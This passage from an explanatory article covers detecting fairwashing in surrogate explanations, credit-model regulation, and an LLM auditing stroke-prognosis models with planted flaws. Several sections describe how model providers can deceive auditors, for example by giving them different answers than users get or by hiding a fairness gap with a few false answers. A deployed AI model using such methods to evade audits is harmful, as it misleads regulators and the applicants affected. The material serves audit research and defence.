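| Surrogate agrees with teacher | 86% | 86% |
| Of the teacher's approvals, surrogate approves | 240 of 300 (80%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Of the teacher's refusals, surrogate approves | 10 of 200 (5%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

The teacher has a 20-point gap, the surrogate has none, and fidelity is the same in both groups. The last two rows show that the surrogate removes the gap by making mistakes that disadvantage group A and favour group B.

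A detector presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, looks for this pattern. It takes the two rates in those rows, along with the matching rates for refusals, and combines them into one number:

divergence = Σ A × log(A / B)

A and B are the values of the same rate in the two groups, and the sum runs over all four rates. It is zero if the groups' rates are identical and about 0.23 in the example. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as manipulated.

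The threshold can't be zero, because honest surrogates also tend to understate unfairness. Suppose a surrogate approves a share T of the people the teacher approves and a share F of those it refuses, and that both shares are the same in each group. Then

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × teacher's gap

If a surrogate accepts 90% of the people the model accepts (T) and 10% of those it rejects (F) in each group, a 20-point gap between groups shrinks to 16 points without any manipulation. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this accidental kind of fairwashing is impossible to eliminate when the model is unfair. Their proof doesn't rule out catching a company that understates the gap further.

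Honest and manipulated surrogates are hard to tell apart in practice. The divergence generally rose as the team made surrogates look fairer, but sometimes only slightly. For decision trees imitating a random forest, the average divergence rose from 0.149 under light manipulation to 0.227 under heavy manipulation on the Broward data, but only from 0.048 to 0.054 on Bank Marketing.

Shamsabadi and colleagues also simulated a company that knows about the detector and keeps its surrogate under the threshold. On the Broward data, one teacher had a parity gap of 21.4 points. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could present a surrogate with no gap. At 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 10.7 points. The team calls the detector robust on this evidence, but the company could still hide half the gap. The stricter threshold also has a drawback. Lightly manipulated logistic surrogates of the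 same kind of teacher averaged 0.101, so it would flag roughly half of them, and probably some that were not manipulated.

The detector needs no access to the teacher beyond decisions that people have already received. This is an advantage because complainants can supply those decisions and the company can't rewrite them. But the same decisions can be used to calculate the teacher's parity gap among the complainants, so the detector is useful mainly for showing that an explanation was deceptive, which is a separate charge from discrimination.

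### When the company answers the auditor differently

An auditor who can query the teacher can do more, such as submit the same application twice with only the applicant's race changed. The auditor can also compare the surrogate with the teacher on their own cases, though the 2021 results suggest that overall agreement will look fine. If the auditor measures the teacher's gap directly instead, the company can give the auditor different answers from those it gives its customers.

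Something similar has happened outside machine-learning audits. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a Reuters investigation into Meta's public advert library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

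Faking a fairness audit takes few false answers:

fewest false answers = (true gap − permitted gap) × people in the smaller group

This is the e/p bound rearranged. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, hiding one percentage point of the gap between the groups takes two false answers, and hiding ten points takes 20.

One defence is for the auditor to keep a private set of cases with known true outcomes. False answers make the model look less accurate, so the auditor becomes suspicious if it makes more errors than a good model should. The data must stay private because, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, a company that knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both plausible and fair. They point out that the 2022 detector has this weakness because it relies on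 the company's own model for its reference.

In experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points if the risk of detection was ignored. On the easy task of recognising whether someone is smiling, the gap a company could hide without detection fell towards zero as the audit grew to 5,000 cases. It did not fall towards zero for predicting employment, because models make many ordinary errors on that task and a company's false answers are hard to tell apart from them. Lending and bail decisions are likely to be closer to the employment task.

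A second approach compares the company's answers to the auditor with what its users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) shows that the data on what users see can contain errors, as long as the auditor knows the error rate. In the paper's test, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. Among 127 cross-checked cases, the auditor would expect about seven mismatches from an honest company and about 19 from one that had falsified a tenth of its answers.

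With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. It fails if the company supplies the estimate of the error rate, because the company can overstate the rate and pass off false answers as noise.

Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the company which answers the auditor uses. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then collects a random subset of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up database entries without the owner learning which ones. To check the company's answers, the auditor also includes some cases whose real answers are already known, for example from the company's public service.

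They calculated the chance of catching a company that tries to hide half its parity gap, using 50 check cases. For race in the Broward data, where the gap was 16.4 points, keeping secret which cases count raised the chance from 68% to 90%. For sex in credit-card records, where the gap was 2.8 points, it raised the chance from 20% to 36%. A low chance roughly doubles because a company that doesn't know which cases count has to be more cautious, and in these calculations it hides the whole gap rather than half.

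The scheme requires a regulator with the power to impose it and a set of cases that represents the company's real customers. Because the company knows the full set, it can still falsify answers across it and hope to avoid the check cases, so small gaps remain easy to hide.

Some companies submit a sample of their own decisions instead of answering queries. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines whether statistical tests can detect samples altered to look fair, and describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them.

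All these methods depend on the auditor being honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) deals with a company that colludes with one of several auditors. Cryptographic proofs alone don't solve this problem, because they show that an auditor did the calculation correctly, but not that its inputs were the model's real answers.

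## Consumer lending: audit a complex model or require a simple one

By 2023, lenders were using machine-learning models to decide credit applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology for finance. US lenders that use such models must give rejected applicants reasons and avoid unlawful discrimination, and regulators expect banks to control the risk that a model is wrong. A regulator can pursue these aims by auditing complex models through a surrogate, or by requiring lenders to use models simple enough to read.

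### What the law requires

A lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons. The reasons must be specific, so telling applicants that they fell short of the lender's minimum standard isn't enough. But the lender may choose how it finds those reasons, and it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Official guidance discourages listing more than four or five reasons. Many lenders group related inputs under a broader "reason code", such as delinquency.

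According to FinRegLab, these rules neither approve nor rule out taking the reasons from a surrogate such as LIME. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular on the importance of validating any tool lenders use to explain a complex model, but the circular did not discuss particular techniques, validation methods or accuracy thresholds. A surrogate's reasons are still a legal risk, because the official commentary on Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. A surrogate that matches the model's decisions but relies on different inputs would give applicants the wrong reasons.

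Fair lending law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means using race, sex or another protected characteristic in the decision. Disparate impact means using a neutral criterion that disadvantages a protected group, unless the criterion serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

The second kind has lost much of its federal backing. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. The standard had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by NCLC, a consumer-law centre. The other changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern special-purpose credit programmes and discouraging people from applying, so the duty to give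 reasons stands.

Lenders still can't ignore disparate impact. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that it remains unlawful under many state laws. Private plaintiffs may also try to bring claims under the federal statute, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) advises lenders not to scrap their testing programmes yet. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute.

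The rules on model risk have also loosened. In April 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but its definition of a model covers an ordinary credit score built by machine learning. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, so it cannot require a bank to use a readable model or to explain an opaque one with a surrogate.

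The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers will have to make these systems transparent enough for a lender to interpret the output, but the Act does not prescribe a surrogate or any other method. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for such systems to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

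### A regulator who sees only a summary

The law therefore leaves open whether regulators should audit complex credit models or ban them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021, revised May 2024) analyses this choice as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the most accurate score it can build. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or more caution about loans that would fail in a recession. The regulator cannot take in the lender's whole score and sees only a linear regression of the score on a few inputs. This regression is a surrogate, usually with a large fidelity gap.

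The regulator has two options. It can require the score itself to be a linear formula with a few inputs, and dictate every weight. Or it can allow any score, however complex, as long as the weights in its summary match the ones the regulator sets. Under the second option, the lender's best response is

score = regulator's linear part + lender's remainder

The remainder is the part of the lender's preferred score that its linear summary leaves out. The constraint does not affect this part, so the lender does not change it.

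This invented example uses two inputs from the paper, whether the applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on a home. People with such a credit line are more likely to repay in normal times, so the lender counts it in their favour. But they are less likely to repay in a recession, and the regulator wants it to count against them. Each row of the table covers a quarter of the applicants, and the scores are percentage chances of repayment.

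| Past default | Credit line | Lender's ideal score | Regulator's ideal score | Simple score (past default only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 88 | 92 | 90 |
| No | Yes | 92 | 88 | 90 |
| Yes | No | 68 | 72 | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | 72 | 68 | 70 |

Suppose the regulator can handle only one input. If it requires the simple score, every applicant's score is 2 points from the regulator's ideal. If it allows a complex score and constrains the summary by past default, the constraint has no effect, because the lender and the regulator already agree on the average score for people with a past default (70) and without one (90). The lender then uses its own ideal score, which is 4 points from the regulator's for every applicant, so the regulator does better by requiring the simple score.

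But the regulator could instead constrain the summary by credit line, demanding an average of 78 for people with a credit line and 82 for people without. The lender would then have to subtract 4 points from everyone in the first group and add 4 to everyone in the second, which produces exactly the regulator's ideal score.

Blattner and colleagues call the summary by past default an agnostic explainer, because it uses the inputs that best reproduce the score as a whole. The summary by credit line is a targeted explainer, which uses the inputs that best account for the difference between what the lender wants and what the regulator wants. In the example, the agnostic explainer has an R² of 0.96 against the lender's score but is useless to the regulator. The targeted explainer solves the regulator's problem, even though its R² is only 0.04.

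### When requiring simplicity is best

For the general condition, write L(x) for the lender's ideal score for applicant x and R(x) for the regulator's. Allowing a complex score with a constrained summary is better for the regulator if

lowest average of (L(x) − R(x) − a linear formula)² < lowest average of (R(x) − a linear formula)²

The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has corrected as much as the summary allows. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple score cannot reproduce. So the regulator should require a simple model when the left side is larger, that is, when the disagreement is harder to summarise than the regulator's ideal score. In the example, the right side is 4, and the left side is 16 with the agnostic explainer and 0 with the targeted one.

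Requiring a simple model is therefore better if the two sides disagree strongly about something a short summary can't capture, or if a simple score is nearly as good as a complex one. Rudin claims that the second condition is common for tabular data.

Requiring a simple score never helps if the regulator and the lender agree about every applicant's risk and differ only in which applicants they care about most. An unrestricted score suits both because it can be accurate for every kind of applicant, whereas a simple score has to trade accuracy for some kinds against accuracy for others. This assumes the lender has enough data to estimate risk accurately for everyone, which may not be true of small groups.

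If the regulator wants a smaller gap between racial groups, its ideal score is the lender's score, raised for applicants whose records resemble those of the minority and lowered for the rest. The best inputs for a targeted explainer are then the ones that best predict race, even if they predict repayment poorly.

Unlike the companies in the previous section, the lender in this game can't choose a flattering surrogate, because the regulator picks the inputs. But the game assumes that the lender cares only about accuracy and gives the regulator its real scores.

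### The test on credit bureau data

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the records of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the records to train the models and the rest to evaluate them. The lender's complex score is an ensemble of boosted trees that uses 518 variables to predict whether a person will repay over the next two years. The summaries and the simple linear scores each use five inputs. About a fifth of the people belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, which the team inferred from names and addresses. None of the scores used this information as an input.

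In the table, the approval gap is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants (the demographic parity gap) if the lender accepts everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. The score gap is the difference between the two groups' average predicted repayment chances. Both gaps are in percentage points. R² measures how well the score predicts actual repayment and is calculated from the paper's mean squared errors.

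| Score | Approval gap | Score gap | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.21 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.21 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.15 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

The constrained complex scores had smaller approval gaps than the simple ones and predicted repayment better, so on these measures both sides gain from allowing complexity. But the simple scores did better than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, a simple model reduced the approval gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results table the gaps that remain are 1.8 and 1.0 points. Both simple scores removed more than half of the original gap.

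The near-zero gap with the targeted explainer also depends on the 85% cut-off. Majority applicants still scored 4.0 points higher on average, a slightly larger gap than under the regulator's simple score. A lender that moved the cut-off, or used the score to set interest rates, could still treat the two groups differently.

The team describes the loss of predictive power as small, but the constraints reduce R² by about a quarter. An appendix to the 2023 version reports that a commercially available credit score, used on its own, has a mean squared error of 0.1031, the same as the 518-variable score with the targeted explainer. This comparison may be too harsh, because squared error also penalizes a score that ranks people well but is too high or too low overall. The AUC of the constrained scores would settle whether it is, but the paper does not report it.

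The agnostic explainer mostly used late payments and debts sent to collectors. The targeted one also used the average credit limit and whether people cleared their card balances, which may reflect past exclusion from credit. The constraints change how much such inputs count. With the agnostic explainer, the constraint cut the summary's weight on the share of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent from 0.256 to 0.143, so a share 10 points higher adds 1.1 points less to the predicted risk of default.

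In a second test, the regulator cares only about how well the score predicts defaults in a recession. The team took 50,000 people who had recently been refused a card and assumed all of them would default in a recession and none otherwise. The lender gives the recession a weight of 20%.

In the recession, the mean squared error was 0.156 with either explainer, compared with 0.178 for the unconstrained complex score and 0.175 for the simple score that the regulator would choose. Blattner and colleagues suggest that the choice of explainer hardly mattered because much the same inputs predict default in a recession as in general.

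They conclude that the regulator and the lender again both prefer a constrained complex score to any simple one, but the figures support this only for the regulator. The lender's weighted error is about 0.13 with the constrained complex scores, 0.14 with the regulator's simple score and 0.12 with a simple score the lender chooses. The lender would therefore accept a rule requiring simplicity if it could set the weights itself.

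In a fairness audit, the regulator has to know or estimate each person's race to choose the targeted explainer's inputs. It could use the same information to measure the approval gap directly. The explainer's summary is useful afterwards, because it lets the regulator reduce the gap without adding race to the score.

Even that may be legally risky in the United States. FinRegLab reports that lenders were slow to adopt methods that use data on race to reduce disparities because they feared committing disparate treatment. Some let their compliance teams use these methods but didn't let their model developers do so. Now that Regulation B no longer mentions disparate impact, lenders have less reason to take that risk, except where state law requires it.

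### Testing explanation tools without knowing the right answer

Lenders use tools that explain single decisions to tell rejected applicants what went wrong, because a summary of the whole score doesn't show that. FinRegLab, whose funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre, worked with Blattner and Spiess to test tools from seven companies alongside open-source ones. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the study, lists the open-source tools as LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which scrambles one input at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts. The study covered four models for credit card applications, from a logistic regression with more than 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred.

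Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a complex model's decisions, so the researchers tested the tools by changing the inputs:

1. They took the inputs that a tool had named as important for a refusal, changed their values and recorded how far the model's predictions moved.
2. They did the same with inputs chosen at random, and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones.
3. They compared the results. If the tool is right, changing the inputs it named should have the largest effect.

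The best tools passed this test on both simple and complex models. With the worst tools, changing the inputs they named sometimes moved the predictions in an unexpected direction and had less effect than changing other inputs. FinRegLab uses "fidelity" to mean whether a tool has found the right inputs, which is closer to what a refusal notice needs than whether a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's.

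The test has a weakness when inputs are linked. Someone who has been 90 days late with a payment has also been 30 days late, so changing only one of these entries creates a record of a person who could not exist. The model's output for that record may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

The tools that did well on this test agreed more on which inputs to name than the tools that did badly, but they still differed, especially on complex models. Much of the disagreement came from near-duplicate inputs. One tool might name 30-day delinquencies and another 60-day delinquencies. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers grouped such inputs into families. This supports lenders' practice of giving broad reason codes, although a broad reason tells the applicant less about what to change. The overview gives no agreement rates, so it is hard to tell how often two good tools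 would give the same person the same four reasons.

No tool was best at every task. Many SHAP-based tools did well, but some did not, possibly because of differences in implementation and sampling. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models. A lender that chooses a complex model therefore runs a greater risk of choosing a tool that gives applicants the wrong reasons. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's theory leaves out this risk, because its regulator always gets a correct summary.

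Some reasons also don't fit into a list of inputs. In an example from FinRegLab, a model treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice that lists only late payments omits part of the reason, but adding the balance might lead people to pay down their mortgage and miss payments on other loans.

### Finding the cause of a disparity does not fix it

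Lenders have traditionally tried to reduce disparities by finding the inputs most responsible and removing or adjusting them. Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested this approach, and two of the proposed fixes dropped the inputs that explanation tools had linked most strongly to the disparity. The resulting models predicted defaults substantially less well and were not significantly fairer, probably because a model with hundreds of inputs can recover much of the missing information from those that remain.

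Automated searches gave larger gains in fairness for smaller losses in accuracy, and the gains carried over to a dataset with a different mix of applicants. One method trained the model both to be accurate and to keep the gap between groups small, and varied the weight on each aim to produce a range of models. Another added a second model to detect remaining disparities. The best method varied with the type of model and the measure of disparity. A lender could use these methods without understanding how its model worked, so it could make the model fairer and still be unable to explain a refusal.

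### How much accuracy a readable credit model gives up

Blattner, Stark and colleagues report that the complex models in the FinRegLab study generally did better than the simple ones on both accuracy and disparity, though they note limitations in how the team developed the models. They give no figures for the difference, but the appendix to *Unpacking the Black Box* does, in a comparison of standard methods on the credit bureau data.

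| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 518 variables | 0.867 |
| Neural network | 518 variables | 0.864 |
| Random forest | 518 variables | 0.863 |
| Logistic regression | 518 variables | 0.863 |
| Commercial credit score | The score alone | 0.843 |

Logistic regression came within 0.005 of the boosted trees and matched the random forest. Its R² was 0.26, compared with 0.28 for the boosted trees and at most 0.15 for the five-input scores. Most of the simple scores' loss therefore came from using only five inputs, not from the linear form. Blattner and colleagues repeated their comparison with ten and twenty inputs and report that constrained complex scores still performed better.

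These figures partly support Rudin's claim. Accounting for complicated patterns in the data improved predictions only slightly over a weighted sum, which suggests that credit records resemble criminal records in this respect. But nobody can understand how the score treats an applicant by reading 518 weights, many of them on overlapping inputs. The logistic regression is transparent mainly to a regulator with a computer, who can recalculate any score exactly and test any change to the formula.

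The comparison leaves out the readable models most likely to compete with complex ones. These include scoring systems with around 40 well-chosen inputs and generalised additive models, which did about as well as boosted trees on reoffending data. The compact tree that exactly copied a forest on the FICO credit data, mentioned in the first section, also gives some reason for optimism, though that forest was very small.

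The evidence so far counts against limiting lenders to a handful of inputs, but it doesn't show that a larger readable model would be worse than a complex one with a constrained summary. Rudin's milder proposal, that companies should report how well a readable model performs on the same task, would give regulators the figures to choose between the two.

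## Stroke prognosis: testing an audit with planted flaws

FinRegLab's researchers had no list of the true reasons behind a credit model's decisions, so they could test explanation tools only indirectly. Most audits have the same problem. When an auditor reports no serious fault, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. One way around this is to plant a fault in a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know about it, and see whether the auditor finds it. Including models without a planted fault shows how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

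*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) divides faults into those from the training data, the model itself and the inputs it receives in use. To test explanations, researchers often plant faults in the training data, for example by adding the same mark to every image of one class. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that the mark must be strong enough for the model to learn but natural enough for the test to be realistic.

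In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) instead added the fault to a trained model's output, so they knew its exact size and which patients it affected. The drawback is that such a fault is more sharply defined than one a model learns from bad data.

### The models and their flaws

The data come from the International Stroke Trial, which tested aspirin and heparin on 19,435 patients in 36 countries between 1991 and 1996. *The International Stroke Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) made the records public. Liu and Yang trained their models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 later ones for testing. The models use 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Some predict death within six months, and others predict death or dependency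 on others at six months.

For each outcome, the team trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, for a total of 32. The flaws alter the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a risk of 50% to 27% and a risk of 20% to 8%. Each copy has one flaw:

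- **An underestimated subgroup.** The model subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions at once, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. These subgroups contain 6% to 13% of patients.
- **A reversed risk factor.** A factor that should raise the risk lowers it by the same amount.
- **An implausible step.** The risk jumps or drops by 1 at an arbitrary value, such as an age of 69.

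The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write short programs that sent invented patients to the model being audited and returned the log-odds, but it could not see that model's workings or any real patient's record. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions with a median length of 16 minutes. Each audit produced a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of relationships that a doctor would not expect. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for problems of exactly the three kinds above. Liu and Yang fixed the marking rules before the first audit, and a program applied them.

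### A faithful surrogate with 128 terms

Astra built its surrogates from straight-line terms, hinges (flat up to some value and sloping after it) and products of two inputs. For comparison, Liu and Yang fitted an "analyst's surrogate", an additive model with 42 terms, including two fixed interactions. The table gives each surrogate's fidelity to the audited model's log-odds on the later patients.

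| Audited model | R², Astra | R², analyst | Mean difference, Astra | Mean difference, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

For a patient at 50% risk, a difference of 0.126 in log-odds changes the predicted risk by about 3 percentage points, and the neural networks' difference of 0.269 changes it by about 7. Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be the hardest to copy.

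Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, and the longest had 347. Tripling the length cut the unexplained variance from 4.1% to 2.4%. Length may not account for all of this gain, because Astra chose its terms for each model, while the analyst's surrogate had the same form for every model.

Nobody can keep 128 terms in mind, and experiments suggest that people struggle with far fewer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked people to guess what a linear model would predict for the price of New York apartments. People guessed best when they could see the weights of a model with two inputs. Those who saw the weights of a model with eight inputs did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. This effect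 largely disappeared when the researchers pointed out what was unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people.

How hard a surrogate is to understand depends on the type of its terms as well as their number. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that making an explanation longer added around 10 seconds to people's response times, while introducing new concepts added around 20. Astra's surrogates had a median of about 25 products of two inputs, which may be harder to understand than the other terms.

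The other hundred or so terms are easier to read than one would expect from their number. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no facts that need one number each, so most of these terms must be hinges that trace curves for the other four. A reader could therefore look at 21 numbers, four curves and about 25 products. Yao and colleagues recommend adding readable summaries of this kind when a surrogate has to be complex. Liu and Yang more cautiously call the surrogate a description to test rather than something a clinician can read at a glance.

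Cutting terms can make a model less accurate for small groups. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared an ordinary explainable boosting machine with a version that relies on fewer inputs. On the Adult income data, the sparser model's prediction loss was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial group. It also showed almost no effect of race or sex, probably because it used correlated inputs instead. Both models were trained on real outcomes rather than a teacher's predictions, but a shortened surrogate could likewise lose terms that matter to a small group.

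For these patients, a hospital could avoid the problem by using a readable model from the start. The original logistic regressions have nearly the same form as the 42-term surrogate, and their AUC on later patients was 0.794 for both outcomes, compared with 0.791 and 0.789 for the neural networks. This dataset also supports Rudin's claim about tables of meaningful inputs.

### Why a high R² can hide a flaw

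A serious flaw may account for little of the variance in a model's output, so a surrogate that misses it can still have a high R². Suppose the model subtracts 1 from the log-odds of 10% of patients. The variance of that shift is

0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.09

The total variance can be estimated from the AUC. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula for scores that follow a bell curve with the same variance, σ², among patients who die and patients who survive. For log-odds from a well-calibrated model, it becomes

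AUC = Φ(σ/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. An AUC of 0.79 gives a σ² of about 1.3. The averages of the two groups differ by σ², so the total variance is higher, at about 1.6 for death and 1.7 for death or dependency.

On these assumptions, the flaw makes up 5% to 6% of the total. A surrogate that copied everything except the flaw would still have an R² of about 0.945. Astra's surrogates of the neural networks had an average R² of 0.941, so an auditor could not tell from such a figure whether the missing part was a dangerous error or many harmless details.

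An additive surrogate has no term for a combination of conditions, so it spreads the flaw's effect to other patients. In this invented example, 25% of patients meet the first condition, 40% meet the second, and the two are independent. The last column shows the closest additive fit.

| Patients | Share | Shift in the model | Shift in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 45% | 0 | +0.10 |
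| First only | 15% | 0 | −0.30 |
| Second only | 30% | 0 | −0.15 |
| Both | 10% | −1.00 | −0.55 |

The surrogate now explains half of the flaw's variance, and its R² is about 0.97. But a reader sees two risk factors that look slightly weaker than expected, and no sign that the model badly underestimates the risk of patients with both.

Liu and Yang's results fit this calculation. The analyst's surrogate had no term for either subgroup planted in the logistic regressions, yet its R² was at least 0.968 for all of those models, including the flawed copies. A reversed risk factor is much easier to see, because even a short additive surrogate can show it as a weight with the wrong sign.

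The places where an additive surrogate fails can be useful to an auditor. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a companion study with simulated patients, reports that Astra, without being told to, fitted an additive model to a network's outputs and then looked for groups of patients for whom the network's predictions differed from the additive model's.

### Finding the flaws by probing

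Astra's list of problems in the stroke study came from probing the models, so its success doesn't show that anyone could find the flaws by reading the surrogates. Astra found all eight planted subgroups in every audit, including three that the surrogate's format could not express exactly because they involved an age limit or three conditions at once.

Liu and Yang report that 69 of 72 audits (96%) found the planted flaw. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, this is effectively 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the flaw was the first problem listed.

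Astra failed on one model, a logistic regression with a reversed effect for visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This was the smallest of the planted reversals. The factor's average effect in the original model was 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversed factors. The planted steps and subgroup shifts were all a full unit of log-odds, so the study provides little evidence of how well Astra would find modest errors.

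Liu and Yang also wrote an auditing program, which found all 24 flaws. Like Astra, it used only queries. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. An auditor who knows what to look for may therefore not need a language model. Astra might be better at finding faults that nobody has anticipated, but the study could not test this because the prompt named the three kinds of flaw.

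Astra may also have known the trial's published results, which could have helped it recognise a reversed effect. All the evidence comes from this one trial, whose patients received none of the clot-dissolving drugs now used for strokes.

### False alarms

The 96 audits produced 1,132 reports of problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the model. To pass, a reported subgroup shift or step had to be present on average and measure at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a factor reported as reversed had to lower the risk on average. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures into categories they chose after seeing the results.

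| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| True of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row describe small steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose curves consist of steps. The median step was 0.15, which changes the predicted risk of a patient at 50% by about 4 percentage points. Astra listed an average of 22.5 problems per audit of an explainable boosting machine and 1.5 per audit of a logistic regression. These reports are accurate, but a clinician would have to sort through them to find anything serious.

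The 15% that the program could not find are a more serious concern, especially when the model has no planted flaw. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of such models. The first problem listed passed the check in six of these audits, and in 11 it was not in the model at all.

Suppose that one model in ten has a flaw like the planted ones, and an auditor reads only the first item on each list. At the rates in the study, 100 audits would identify about nine of the ten flawed models, but would also report a problem in about 79 of the other 90. Checking each first item with a program would cut the 79 to about 23. Some of those could be real faults that the models had learned from the data, since nobody guaranteed that the original models were sound.

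### Learning about patients from the model

The list of unexpected relationships tests microscope AI, the idea of studying a model to learn about the world. Astra found 601 of them in the eight original models. Liu and Yang tested each one on the later patients, with the other inputs held constant, and counted it as holding if the effect had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

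Only 68 of Astra's 601 relationships (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A regression that searched the training data directly did better, with 28 of 101 (28%), although it listed only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang first removed the relationships that failed the same test in the training data, the rates were similar, 33% for Astra and 30% for the regression. Excluding repeats, 19 of Astra's relationships passed both tests, and the regression had also found 16 of them.

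A relationship can fail this test because it is too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients. But a faithful account of a model also includes whatever noise the model has learned, and retraining may not reveal that noise. In the companion study, three networks trained on resampled versions of the same data shared interactions that did not exist in the simulation.

### When nobody knows what to look for

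An earlier test with planted faults was much less encouraging. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant hospital tag, stripe pattern or blurred background. The images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

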